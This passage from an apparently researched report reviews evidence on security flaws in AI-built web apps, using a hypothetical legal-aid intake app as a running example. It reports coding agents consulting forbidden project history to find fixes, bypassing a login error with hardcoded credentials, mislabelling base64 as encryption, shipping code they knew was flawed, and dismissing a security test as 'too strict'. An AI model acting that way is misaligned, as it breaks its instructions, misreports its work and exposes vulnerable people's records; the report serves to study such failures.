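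*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that comes closer to real work. Its 200 tasks come from open-source projects. In each case, a human programmer had added a feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked a coding agent to write it again from a description. They ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and a hidden set to check whether the old vulnerability had returned. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%.

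Scores have risen considerably since then. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs the same tasks on new commercial agents. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) presented the company's first table in April, when the best agent wrote secure, working code in 17.3% of the tasks. By June, the best score was 24% (Endor Labs, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, 2026). In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

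Fable 5.1 produced working code for 156 of the scored tasks (87.2%), and 67 of those 156 solutions also passed the security tests. The other 89, or 57% of the working solutions, still contained the flaw. A volunteer who tried out all 156 features would have seen nothing wrong with any of them. Endor Labs had also told the agents to follow good security practice, an instruction a volunteer might not think to give.

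One of the tasks resembles the intake app. It comes from Home Assistant, a program that controls home devices. The original version of its error log page let anyone on the network read the log without logging in. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Fable 5.1 read the surrounding code, noticed that this type of page skipped the login check, and made its version require a login. Every other combination of agent and model that Endor Labs had tested failed the task.

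The scores depend partly on Endor Labs' judgement. It removes solutions it believes an agent copied or remembered, and leaves out a few tasks whose tests are unreasonably strict. The projects are public, so a model may have seen the official fix in training. Some agents also looked up the fix in the project's history, although their instructions forbade it, and one did so in 163 of the 200 tasks. If remembered solutions counted, Fable 5.1 would score 41.3%.

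Other tests are consistent with these findings but don't settle how fast security is changing. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also recreated situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, and the best agent solved 23.8% of the tasks correctly and securely. A researcher at Invicti, another security company, generated more than 20,000 complete web apps with various models for *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025). The researcher found that security had improved overall since the early days of AI code, but that several weaknesses remained very common. This is more encouraging than Veracode's flat average. The results could differ because the two companies set different tasks, and because an average across many models can stay level while the best ones improve.

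### Whether human-written apps do better

People also write insecure apps, so a high rate of flaws in generated apps doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. Deng and colleagues print their results next to figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on web security. In OWASP's data, 3.74% of apps had broken access control, against 64% in the audit. Taken at face value, these figures would make AI-built apps 17 times as likely to have the flaw.

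The paper warns against this comparison because the two datasets differ greatly in what they cover and how the testers looked for flaws. An app that gets one quick automated test will appear to have fewer flaws than an identical app that gets four AI reviews and an inspection by two specialists. Escape and Deng's team both studied AI-built apps, yet their counts of flaws per app differed by a factor of about 16. Differences in method could therefore account for much or all of the gap with OWASP. The paper draws only a weak conclusion from the rankings, that injection and authentication failures seem relatively more prominent in its sample.

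SusVibes also cannot show whether agents write safer code than people. Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks because human programmers had got them wrong, so the original human versions would all fail the security tests. An agent that gets 37% of the tasks right has done better than those programmers did on those tasks. This does not show that it writes safer code than people in general, because the benchmark excludes most of their successful work. SecureVibeBench has the same bias.

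Two other findings suggest that AI-written code is less secure, though neither is strong evidence. TechTarget cites the security company Apiiro, which reported that developers using AI shipped code three to four times as fast but produced security findings at about ten times the rate. If both figures are per month, the same amount of code had about three times as many findings. But these were professional developers, and a security finding is not a confirmed vulnerability. Trend Micro saw signs of AI-generated code in 42.6% of the MCP servers it had confirmed by hand to be vulnerable, a share it considered disproportionate. Rushed projects may be more likely both to use AI and to be careless, so AI may not be what made these servers unsafe.

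A fair comparison would put human-written apps of similar size, age and purpose through the same audit. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to say that generated apps are often vulnerable, but not how much more or less vulnerable they are than apps a hired developer would have delivered. Whatever the result, a developer who learns of a flaw can usually understand and fix it, while the volunteer has to go back to the tool that generated the app.

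### Applying the rate to civil society apps

Nobody appears to have published an audit of apps that charities, activist groups or legal-aid organisations built with AI. The 64% rate of broken access control is the best starting point for an app like the intake app, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

The rate could be higher for apps built by civil society groups. People who publish a project on GitHub with a description probably know more about software, on average, than a volunteer at a legal clinic. The clinic's intake app also needs far more access rules than a personal website without accounts, because it has to treat strangers, applicants, caseworkers and coordinators differently, and the assistant can get any of those rules wrong.

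The rate could be lower for civil society groups because many of them build simple things. A map of projects with no login and no private records, for example, needs little access control. The tools have also improved. Supabase began making new tables inaccessible by default at the end of May 2026, and the best agents' scores on SusVibes more than doubled between April and September. Many of the audited apps were probably built before these improvements, so an app that a volunteer makes this month may be safer than the audit suggests, though new models do not fix apps that are already online.

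The severity ratings may apply less well to civil society groups than the vulnerability rate does. Deng and colleagues used a general scale for web apps, on which a reviewer might rate a leak of names and phone numbers from a shop as moderate. The same leak could have much worse consequences for a group serving at-risk people.

Even a small audit of such apps would narrow the uncertainty. If researchers checked 50 at random and found broken access control in 32, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 76%. They would need the groups' permission and a way to test without reading anyone's records, which may be why nobody has done it. But a group can decide whether to put an unchecked app online without a precise figure. If the rate for legal-aid apps were only half the audit's rate, almost one in three would still let somebody see or change records they shouldn't.

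## Why the assistant and the builder both miss the flaw

A flaw can expose people only after a coding assistant writes it and a builder publishes it. Deng and colleagues studied the assistant's part by tracing the 1,186 vulnerabilities in their audit back to the changes that introduced them. Researchers studying the builder's part have mostly observed programmers and students. None of this evidence comes from civil society apps.

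### Eight ways a flaw gets into an app

For each vulnerability, two of the researchers separately read the faulty code, the comments around it and the record of earlier changes. Each then described how the flaw had come about, without using a preset list of causes. Their labels largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (the measure allows for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). They then merged similar labels until further cases produced no new categories, which left eight failure modes in three groups.

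In a memory defect, the project already has a protection, or a note that it needs one, but the assistant doesn't apply it. An assistant works from its instructions, the project's files and the recent conversation, and has no complete record of earlier security decisions. In an objective defect, getting something to work takes priority over keeping it secure. In a knowledge defect, the assistant, the user or both don't recognise that the app needs a certain protection.

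| Failure mode | Group | Share of vulnerabilities | Share of these rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rules | Knowledge | 55.5% | 58% |
| Demo-oriented design | Objective | 14.7% | 79% |
| Protections not carried to the rest of the code | Memory | 9.3% | 66% |
| Fixes that weaken a check | Objective | 8.4% | 77% |
| Security steps left to the user | Knowledge | 6.1% | 67% |
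| Forgotten temporary code | Memory | 4.2% | 90% |
| Invented technical details | Knowledge | 1.1% | Not given |
| Insecure instructions | Knowledge | 0.8% | 100% |

The researchers inferred the causes from the code and its history rather than from users' conversations with the assistant, and they counted an insecure instruction only if a trace of it survived in the project. If a builder typed "skip the login for now" into a chat, the resulting flaw might look as if the assistant had left out a rule unprompted. Users therefore probably asked for more of the flaws than the 0.8% counted. The ranking of causes was much the same for apps made with Claude Code and with Lovable.

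### Rules that the builder did not state

More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the app needed but nobody had stated. Typical rules are to store passwords only in scrambled form, check what people type before using it, and enforce permissions on the server. One audited app inserted a reply from an outside service into its web page without neutralising any code the reply might contain, which made cross-site scripting possible.

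In the intake app, the volunteer asked for a private page where caseworkers can read the cases. A colleague at the legal-aid group would take this to mean that nobody else can read them. But an assistant can produce a page that matches the request without making the server check who sends "list all cases". The server also has to make this check for "fetch case 212" and for the photos of identity documents, and the volunteer mentioned neither.

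Deng and colleagues suggest that assistants either lack such rules or don't apply them unless the request mentions them. The second explanation is more likely for common rules, because assistants sometimes point out a risk and still leave it in the code. The flaws in this group vary widely in severity, and a smaller share of them are serious than in the other groups with a reported figure. But the group is so large that it accounts for about half of the critical and high-severity flaws in the audit.

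### Shortcuts that stay in the app

Assistants often build software to the standard of a demonstration, which only has to look right for a few minutes. One audited app stored the tokens that gave access to users' accounts in the browser, after passing them through a function named "encrypt". The function only converted them to base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. The code included a comment that this was for a demo. A builder who asked whether the tokens were encrypted could easily have been told that they were.

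Suppose the volunteer wants to show the intake app to colleagues. The assistant makes up one password for all the caseworkers and puts the check in the page's code, where any visitor can read it. The demo goes well, and the group starts entering real cases the next day. The password works, so nobody asks the assistant to replace it. In the audit, demo-oriented design often let people get past the login or exposed secret keys.

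Repairs can do similar damage, even to an app that was safe when it went online. In another audited app, users were getting an error from Supabase's login service. The assistant bypassed it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. If the intake app's caseworkers can't log in, the volunteer will probably paste in the error message and ask for a fix. The assistant could correct the faulty setting, or it could add a route that avoids the login service. Either would make the error disappear, and the volunteer would check only whether the caseworkers can log in.

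In forgotten temporary code, unlike in demo-oriented design, the assistant has marked the work as unfinished. One audited app had a login that looked up the user's email address but never checked the password. The code contained a comment about adding the check later, followed by "For now, just log them in." If the intake app had this flaw, anyone who knew a caseworker's email address could read the cases. The volunteer would never notice, because a person testing their own login types the correct password.

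### Protections that cover only part of the app

Sometimes the assistant adds the right protection but doesn't apply it everywhere it is needed. In one audited app, it wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of requests, but didn't add it to 11 older ones. A new feature can also bypass a check that the rest of the app already has.

The intake app might go online without a server check on "list all cases". A month later the volunteer asks for a button that lets only caseworkers export the cases to a spreadsheet. The assistant adds a proper check to the export. The volunteer signs in with a test account that isn't a caseworker's, tries the button and gets an error message, as expected. This test could leave the volunteer more confident, although the same account can still fetch every case through "list all cases".

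Human developers also write temporary code and lose track of plans. Deng and colleagues point out that conventional teams have ways of catching these mistakes, such as code review and a release gate, a check that an app must pass before going online. AI-built apps are often built too quickly for such checks. The audited apps came from a collection of 9,041 projects, in which the median time between the first and last recorded change was just over eight days.

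### Mistakes that involve the user

In 6.1% of cases, the app was safe only if the user did something the assistant had left to them. One assistant wrote code that saved copies of the database as backup files, leaving the user to keep those files out of the published project. The user uploaded everything to a public page on GitHub, including people's email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would probably have excluded the files out of habit. If the volunteer building the intake app asked for backups and later shared the code with another legal-aid group, the shared files could include the case records.

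Users can also ask for something unsafe. In one project, the assistant's standing instructions were to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a few places further along the alphabet, and the assistant did so. The intake app's volunteer might ask for web addresses that end in applicants' phone numbers, so that applicants can follow their cases without a password. Anyone who knew a woman's number, including an abusive husband, could then open her case.

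In the remaining cases, the assistant relied on a technical detail it had invented. One app called an encryption function that didn't exist, and its error-handling code let it keep running without effective encryption. The intake app could save asylum stories unencrypted in the same way, even though the volunteer had asked for encryption and the code appeared to provide it. Such inventions are rare among the confirmed flaws, partly because many cause visible failures and get fixed.

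### What programmers overlook

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on how people judge AI-written code. The experiment used Codex, an early OpenAI model, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The analysis covered five short security tasks completed by 47 people, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. Most were students, and all had to show they could read a simple piece of code.

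The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. When asked to write code that adds a record to a database, 36% of them left it open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without it. Yet on every task, the group with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure answers.

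The sample was small, and when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The study is stronger evidence that people misjudge the security of their code than that AI makes the code less secure.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers. Each completed one task with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, and another without it. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let an app count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers said in advance that they would assess security.

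Copilot made a large difference to whether the code worked. On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers who used it produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 who did not. It made no significant difference to security, and none of the developers wrote a fully secure solution to either task. On the Gmail task, Copilot therefore doubled the number of programs that worked but were insecure. AI can let people who couldn't otherwise get a program to work put an insecure one online.

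After each task, the developers said whether they believed they had solved it securely. They said they had not in only 11 of 88 cases, 3 with Copilot and 8 without. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so this study doesn't show that AI caused the overconfidence. The study also used a strict standard, in which a solution with a single misuse counted as insecure. Still, these were professionals who knew that the researchers would check for flaws, and they mostly failed to recognise the flaws in their own code.

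Even people who have just discussed security can fail to mention it when they ask an assistant for code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini. The paper reports that none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, although one passage puts the number at 12. Several had named the relevant dangers in the interview minutes earlier. They tended to leave security checks until afterwards, and only two found a flaw that the task hadn't mentioned.

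One of the two was writing code to handle users' requests to update their profiles. She noticed that the code took the user's identity from the contents of the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. If the intake app let applicants correct their phone numbers this way, an informer could replace a stranger's number with their own and receive the caseworker's calls. The engineer had only about a year and a half of professional experience, and several colleagues more senior than her missed critical flaws. After finishing, the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer described a problem he hadn't considered.

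The study had too few participants to show how common such lapses are. The setting may also have made people less careful, since one engineer was satisfied with code that he said he wouldn't accept at work.

Distrust doesn't reliably lead people to check. In *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), 61 students from a university security class used a model that the researchers had secretly trained to suggest insecure code. Of the 31 students who had said they distrusted the security of AI-written code, 28 submitted the insecure version on the first task. In total, 58 students did so on the first task and 60 on the second. These figures measure how often people notice a flaw when the instructions don't mention security. They can't be used to estimate how often ordinary assistants make such mistakes, because this model was trained to make them.

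An assistant may, however, help people who know little about security to catch up. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), participants without security experience scored slightly higher on security than those with it when both groups used Gemini, and almost the same when neither did. The overall effect of security experience narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

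### People who cannot program

The participants in these studies could at least read code, and many had studied security, but they often failed to use what they knew unless something reminded them. The intake app's volunteer knows less, so there is little reason to expect the volunteer to catch more flaws. The comparisons between working with and without AI are less applicable, because the volunteer's alternative to AI is the old spreadsheet rather than code written by hand. The tasks also differed from the intake app's main problem, which is deciding who may see which record.

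Overconfidence may not carry over to non-programmers either, because they may be well aware that they can't read code. The most direct evidence is a survey of 162 people who build software with AI, reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026). A third of them had no formal programming training or professional experience, a third were novices and the rest were professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code, and the non-programmers typically agreed that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems.

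About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-programmers. Non-programmers also tended to agree that they sometimes give up on fixing a problem because they can't understand the code, while professionals tended to disagree. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much practice people had, being a non-programmer or a professional no longer predicted these differences. This suggests that people learn to check code through practice, but a volunteer who builds one app won't get much practice.

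The survey is a limited guide to the intake app. The answers were self-reported, and fewer than a third of the non-programmers had made web or mobile apps. The survey also asked about code quality in general, so someone who agreed that AI code hides problems may not have thought about strangers reading a database. When the researchers asked what would make AI-written code safer or easier to trust, reliability was the most prominent theme, and safety and privacy were the least common.

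Older research on spreadsheets may help explain why people trust software that runs. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes studies in which ordinary spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong result than to reject a right one. Seeing the spreadsheet produce numbers made them more confident, even with no sign that the numbers were correct. In a more recent study, beginning programmers assumed that AI-written code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs, so a general warning on an app builder's website may have little effect.

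Plain-language explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of business users analysing data, cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. If the volunteer asks why the case list is secure, a fluent answer about the login page could make them more confident without making the app any safer.

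Non-programmers can still find many faults on their own. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one of its authors, a primary school teacher in Romania, made an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the app, tested it, and had the tool fix its mistakes, some of them significant. She had taken an online course and made more than 20 other things with Google's AI, so she was better prepared than most volunteers. This is good evidence that a patient person can get an app to do what they specified, but this kind of testing finds a missing access rule only if the specification includes that rule.

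Enrichlead was a paid service whose founder had no technical background. According to the research review *Vibe Coding*, he announced in March 2025 that he had built it without writing any code by hand. Within 48 hours, people were exploiting keys they had found in its web page and bypassing its payment screen, and he soon shut it down.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who can't program notice security flaws in apps they build for real users. It is therefore unknown how often someone like the intake app's volunteer would miss one.

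### A step left to someone who does not know it exists

Deng and colleagues describe a mismatch between responsibility and ability. The assistant does most of the design and programming, but many assistants still leave the user to review security, put the app online safely and maintain it. That division makes sense for a programmer who uses the assistant to save typing, but a volunteer who isn't a programmer relies on it for the whole job and may not know that the job includes a security review.

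Suppose the assistant finishes the intake app and adds, at the end of a long message, that the access policies need a review before launch. A developer would know this was work still to be done. The volunteer sees a finished app with a login page and cannot tell whether the note is a routine disclaimer or a warning that anyone can read the cases. Even if the volunteer asks for a review, somebody has to act on the result. One of the professionals studied by Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review his code for security and received several recommendations, at least one of which could have helped with a real flaw, but he ended the task without making any changes.

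Lovable's argument that customers are responsible for protecting their own apps' data holds only if customers can turn what they know about their clients into database rules. The volunteer knows that applicants must never see one another's stories, but may think this too obvious to mention. The assistant could write the rule in a few lines, but the volunteer has asked only for a page where caseworkers can read the cases.

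## How far prompts and stronger models reduce the flaws

If an assistant leaves out a protection because nobody mentioned it, the easiest remedy is to mention security in the request, and another is to use a better model. Two controlled experiments from 2026 tested how the wording of a request changes the security of web apps, and one also compared models. In both, adding a few words to the request removed a large share of the problems but left many. Neither experiment used apps made for civil society groups.

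### Replaying 70 past flaws

For 70 vulnerabilities from their audit, Deng and colleagues restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared. They asked an AI agent to build the same feature again, then checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The 70 cases covered every failure mode except invented technical details, which are hard to reproduce reliably.

In the baseline condition, GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models, received a short request in the style of a non-expert. Each of the seven other conditions changed one thing. One used the weaker model, one used the stronger model, and four changed the wording of the request. The last gave the agent a security-hardening skill, a ready-made file of security instructions to follow while it works. No request revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for.

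The researchers ran each case three times under each condition, for 210 runs per condition and 1,680 in total. An earlier version of the study had 360 runs, so older summaries may give different figures.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
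| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request to review its own changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Security-hardening skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for code ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, although the phrase doesn't mention security. The hardening skill did about as well, with a difference of only two runs, which is too small to be meaningful. The researchers didn't test the two together, so it is unknown whether using both would work better than using one.

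Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the rate. After reading records of the agents' work, Deng and colleagues concluded that the detail made the agents follow the request more literally and rely less on their own security judgement. They advise people not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. A conscientious volunteer could easily make this mistake by asking a chatbot to turn a plain description of the intake app into a professional specification and pasting in the result. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers wrote the instructions, and a security engineer's specification would presumably do better.

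In a comparison of three models from the same company and generation, the strongest did no better than the middle one, though both did clearly better than the weakest.

Chance also affected whether the flaw appeared. In 22% of the groups of three identical runs, it appeared in some runs but not others. Two chapters of the legal-aid group could therefore type the same request into the same tool and get one safe app and one unsafe app. With this much variation, the small improvements from asking for a review or for well-structured code may be due to chance.

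The production request worked best on security rules that nobody had stated, cutting the flaw rate from 24% to 6%. It helped less with repairs that weaken a check, where the rate fell from 48% to 26%. So even if the volunteer asks for production quality at the start, pasting in an error message a month later could still lead the assistant to introduce a vulnerability. The request also did not make the assistant reliably overrule unsafe instructions. In the four cases with such an instruction, the flaw appeared in 3 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline, though these numbers are too small to show that the request made things worse.

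### Six decisions in one app

Even the lower rates are a problem for an app whose safety depends on several decisions. Suppose the intake app depends on six: who can list the cases, who can fetch a single case, who can open the identity photos, who can create an account, where the secret keys go, and whether the case page stops code typed into a story from running.

If each of the six decisions independently has a 25.7% chance of going wrong, the chance that all six go right is 0.743⁶, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one flaw is about 83%. At 11.0% per decision, it is about 50%. To bring it below 10%, the group would need to cut the risk per decision to about 1.7%.

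This example illustrates how risks compound and is not a forecast for a real app. Deng and colleagues chose the replayed cases because they had gone wrong before, so the risk for an ordinary decision is probably lower. An assistant's mistakes may also be linked, for example if it forgets the same check on every request, which would lower the chance that an app has at least one flaw.

### A security paragraph added to 400 apps

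The replay experiment tested one feature at a time. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) measured the effect of a longer instruction on complete apps. Andročec wrote descriptions of 100 web apps, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user, and finalized them before generating any code. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, then built every app twice, once from the description alone and once with the same security paragraph added to each description.

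Among other things, the paragraph told the agents to scramble stored passwords, check everything users type, keep secret keys out of the code, and enforce "proper access control so users can act only on their own resources."

Andročec ran the same scanners on all 400 apps and counted their findings, which are warnings that something matches a pattern the scanner looks for. Some scanners read the code for risky commands, some look up the app's components in lists of known flaws, and others visit the running app and note missing protections. After setting aside 832 likely false alarms, Andročec had 6,721 findings but didn't test whether an attacker could exploit any of them, so they are a rougher measure than the confirmed vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

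The paragraph reduced the average number of findings per app from about 20 to 13.5. Adjusted for the tool and the type of app, the reduction was 35% (95% interval 29% to 40%), and it was similar for both agents. It seemed larger in simple apps (around 40%) than in complex ones (26% to 30%), but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that difference.

Most of the improvement was in general hygiene, such as safer cookie settings, less revealing error messages, and security headers, which tell a visitor's browser to restrict what a page can do. These are worth having, but the intake app's main problem is access control. A scanner with default settings can't distinguish caseworkers from other users, so it can't detect whether the case list has gone to the wrong person. The experiment therefore can't show how often the sentence on access control worked.

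### Why high-severity warnings rose

Total findings fell, but the number rated high-severity rose from 301 to 398. The increase came entirely from the apps' dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that an app needs to run.

| High-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| In the code the agents wrote | 103 | 54 |
| In dependencies | 198 | 344 |
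| Total | 301 | 398 |

The agents installed more packages to meet the security requirements, raising the average number an app declared from about three to more than six. For example, an agent might add a package called `bcrypt` to scramble passwords, which brings in other packages that help install it. Scanners check all of these against public lists of known flaws and issue a warning for each match. Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came only with the new dependencies. The flaws were in their supporting packages, so someone reading the app's own code would not have seen them.

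In the JavaScript apps, where Andročec could make this comparison, the packages were not more dangerous on average. The number of high-severity warnings per declared dependency stayed flat or fell slightly, depending on how it was calculated. A listed flaw may also be in a part of the package that the app never uses. But somebody still has to keep the extra packages up to date, and nobody at the legal-aid group knows they are there.

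Some of the packages were unnecessary. Andročec looked at 38 pairs of JavaScript apps whose descriptions didn't mention users or accounts. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 apps included packages for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. The agents apparently treated some of the requirements as features to build. A group that wants a public map of its projects should therefore ask only for the protections a map needs, because a login system would give the group more to maintain.

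The choice of package also mattered. Twelve apps used only alternatives that do the same jobs without the supporting packages, and none of them had a high-severity dependency warning. The 67 apps that used at least one of the three troublesome packages had about five such warnings each. Andročec noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and 11 of the 12 apps came from Claude Code, so the pattern still needs to be tested. A volunteer is unlikely to know that `bcryptjs` might be a better choice than `bcrypt`, but an app builder's staff could build that preference into the tool once for all their customers.

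By contrast, Andročec's earlier pilot, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), found no high-severity issues in the apps built with security instructions, but it covered only twelve programs.

### Reminders on harder tasks

A harder test suggests that reminders help some models much more than others. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. Each task described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it resisted an attack. The best of six models, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks.

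The researchers then gave four of the models the same tasks with an added sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

One sentence brought a large gain for three of the models with almost no loss of working code, but it helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro very little. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat the test with Claude Fable 5 or Kimi-K3, so how much the sentence would help them is unknown.

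Results also varied by type of flaw. Without the reminder, the models did best at memory safety, where the protection is usually a check beside the code being written. They did much worse when the protection depended on a policy that the description left out. They succeeded in 18% of attempts at access control tasks and in only one of 144 attempts at tasks where the app had to withhold information. Those 144 attempts covered only eight vulnerabilities, but the success rate was still among the lowest with the reminder.

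This limits how much general advice such as "make it secure" can help the intake app. The volunteer would do better to add a plain sentence about who may read what: "Only the caseworker assigned to a case may read it, and applicants may not read any cases." The volunteer understands this rule completely, so it differs from the technical detail that backfired in the replay experiment.

More specific guidance can make code more secure, but it can also stop features from working. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) used a program to select security requirements for each task from their own manual. With these requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 passed every security test on 78% of 59 short tasks, up from 44% without them. But the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance.

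In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the server code for 28 apps. The requirements raised the share of working apps that resisted every attack from 65% to 86%, but fewer apps worked (21, down from 26), so the number that worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18. Some apps failed only because they were stricter than the tests allowed for. For instance, one required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a password of five. These were small tests of Farinha's own tool, with one attempt per task.

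A real group could accept longer passwords, but a volunteer who sees a rejected password or a blocked upload may ask the assistant to get rid of the error, and the assistant may do so by removing the protection. *SecureVibe* (2026), a study of training models to write safer code, similarly concluded that security hints in a prompt can't reliably improve security without harming functionality.

### What newer models change

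Deng and colleagues found no gain from GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, did better. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) compared Sol and Astra using the same agent and the same SusVibes tasks from open-source projects. Sol wrote working and secure code for 20.1% of the tasks and Astra for 34.1%. Part of the gain came from Astra getting more features working, but a larger share of its working solutions was also secure, about 42% compared with 30% for Sol. Claude Opus 5, with a different agent, wrote working and secure code for 32.4% of the tasks.

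Endor Labs gives every agent a general security reminder, so these scores already include its effect. The scores are better evidence about changes to existing software than about an app built from scratch.

Other tests show that models have become much better at writing working code, but that the code is still often insecure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that gave 200 tasks to four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash). These models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions.

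Six of the 11 models in this year's round passed only 50% to 53% of the security tests on Veracode's shorter tasks. Claude and GPT-6 models led a newer ranking by the end of October, but Fadilpašić (2026) called the progress slow in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

The tests differ too much to combine into one rate of improvement. A group that can choose its model should still avoid the weakest ones, since Luna reintroduced flaws about one and a half times as often as Terra. But a newer model will also produce a working app more often, so the volunteer will see fewer of the failures that might have prompted someone to look at the code.

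### Recognising a flaw without fixing it

Some flaws remain even when the agent has recognised the risk. In the replay experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs across all conditions. In 90 of them (21%), the agent's record shows that it had recognised the risk before delivering the flawed code. Deng and colleagues found that the agent often wrote a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

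The count includes only runs in which the agent mentioned the risk without being asked. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, also asked agents about the risk directly. They removed a piece of code from real software projects and had agents write the missing part. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one in which it was unsafe. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of safe solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was unsafe.

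The researchers then took flawed solutions by three of the models and asked each model in the same conversation, "Does it contain any bugs?" The models identified the specific flaw 70% of the time on average. But when they delivered the work, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned of the flaw in only 12% of its flawed solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 had never warned of it. When the researchers instead asked why they had written the code that way, the models said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

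These projects were written in C and C++, and their flaws were memory-handling errors, which are unlike faults in the intake app's access rules. In a separate test on web apps, unsafe neighbouring apps had a much smaller effect, lowering the share of working, secure solutions by about three percentage points compared with having no neighbours. Still, if the assistant leaves "list all cases" unprotected, it may do the same when the volunteer asks for a page of caseworkers' notes. Telling the agents to be careful or to follow good security practice narrowed the gap in results between safe and unsafe surrounding code but did not close it.

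The 70% figure seems to conflict with the replay experiment, where asking the agent to review its changes barely helped. One likely reason is that Deng and colleagues asked for the review in the original instruction, whereas Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the code was finished. The models and the flaws also differed. Sun and colleagues measured only whether a model could name the flaw, not whether it would repair it.

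They also asked only models that had written flawed code, so the result doesn't show how often a model would report a bug in safe code. A volunteer who gets a list of five problems can't tell which are real. A model may also find a problem and decide not to fix it. Security experts who examined Kimi-K3's failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes noticed a security problem through its own tests, then dismissed it on the grounds that "the test is too strict".

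A second model might catch some of the flaws the first one misses. For 44% of the tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code, while the best single model did so for 25%. After finishing the intake app, the volunteer could ask a different AI assistant to check whether anyone other than a caseworker can read the cases, and to fix any flaws it finds. None of these experiments measured how many flaws this would remove.

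## When a coding assistant should ask, warn or refuse

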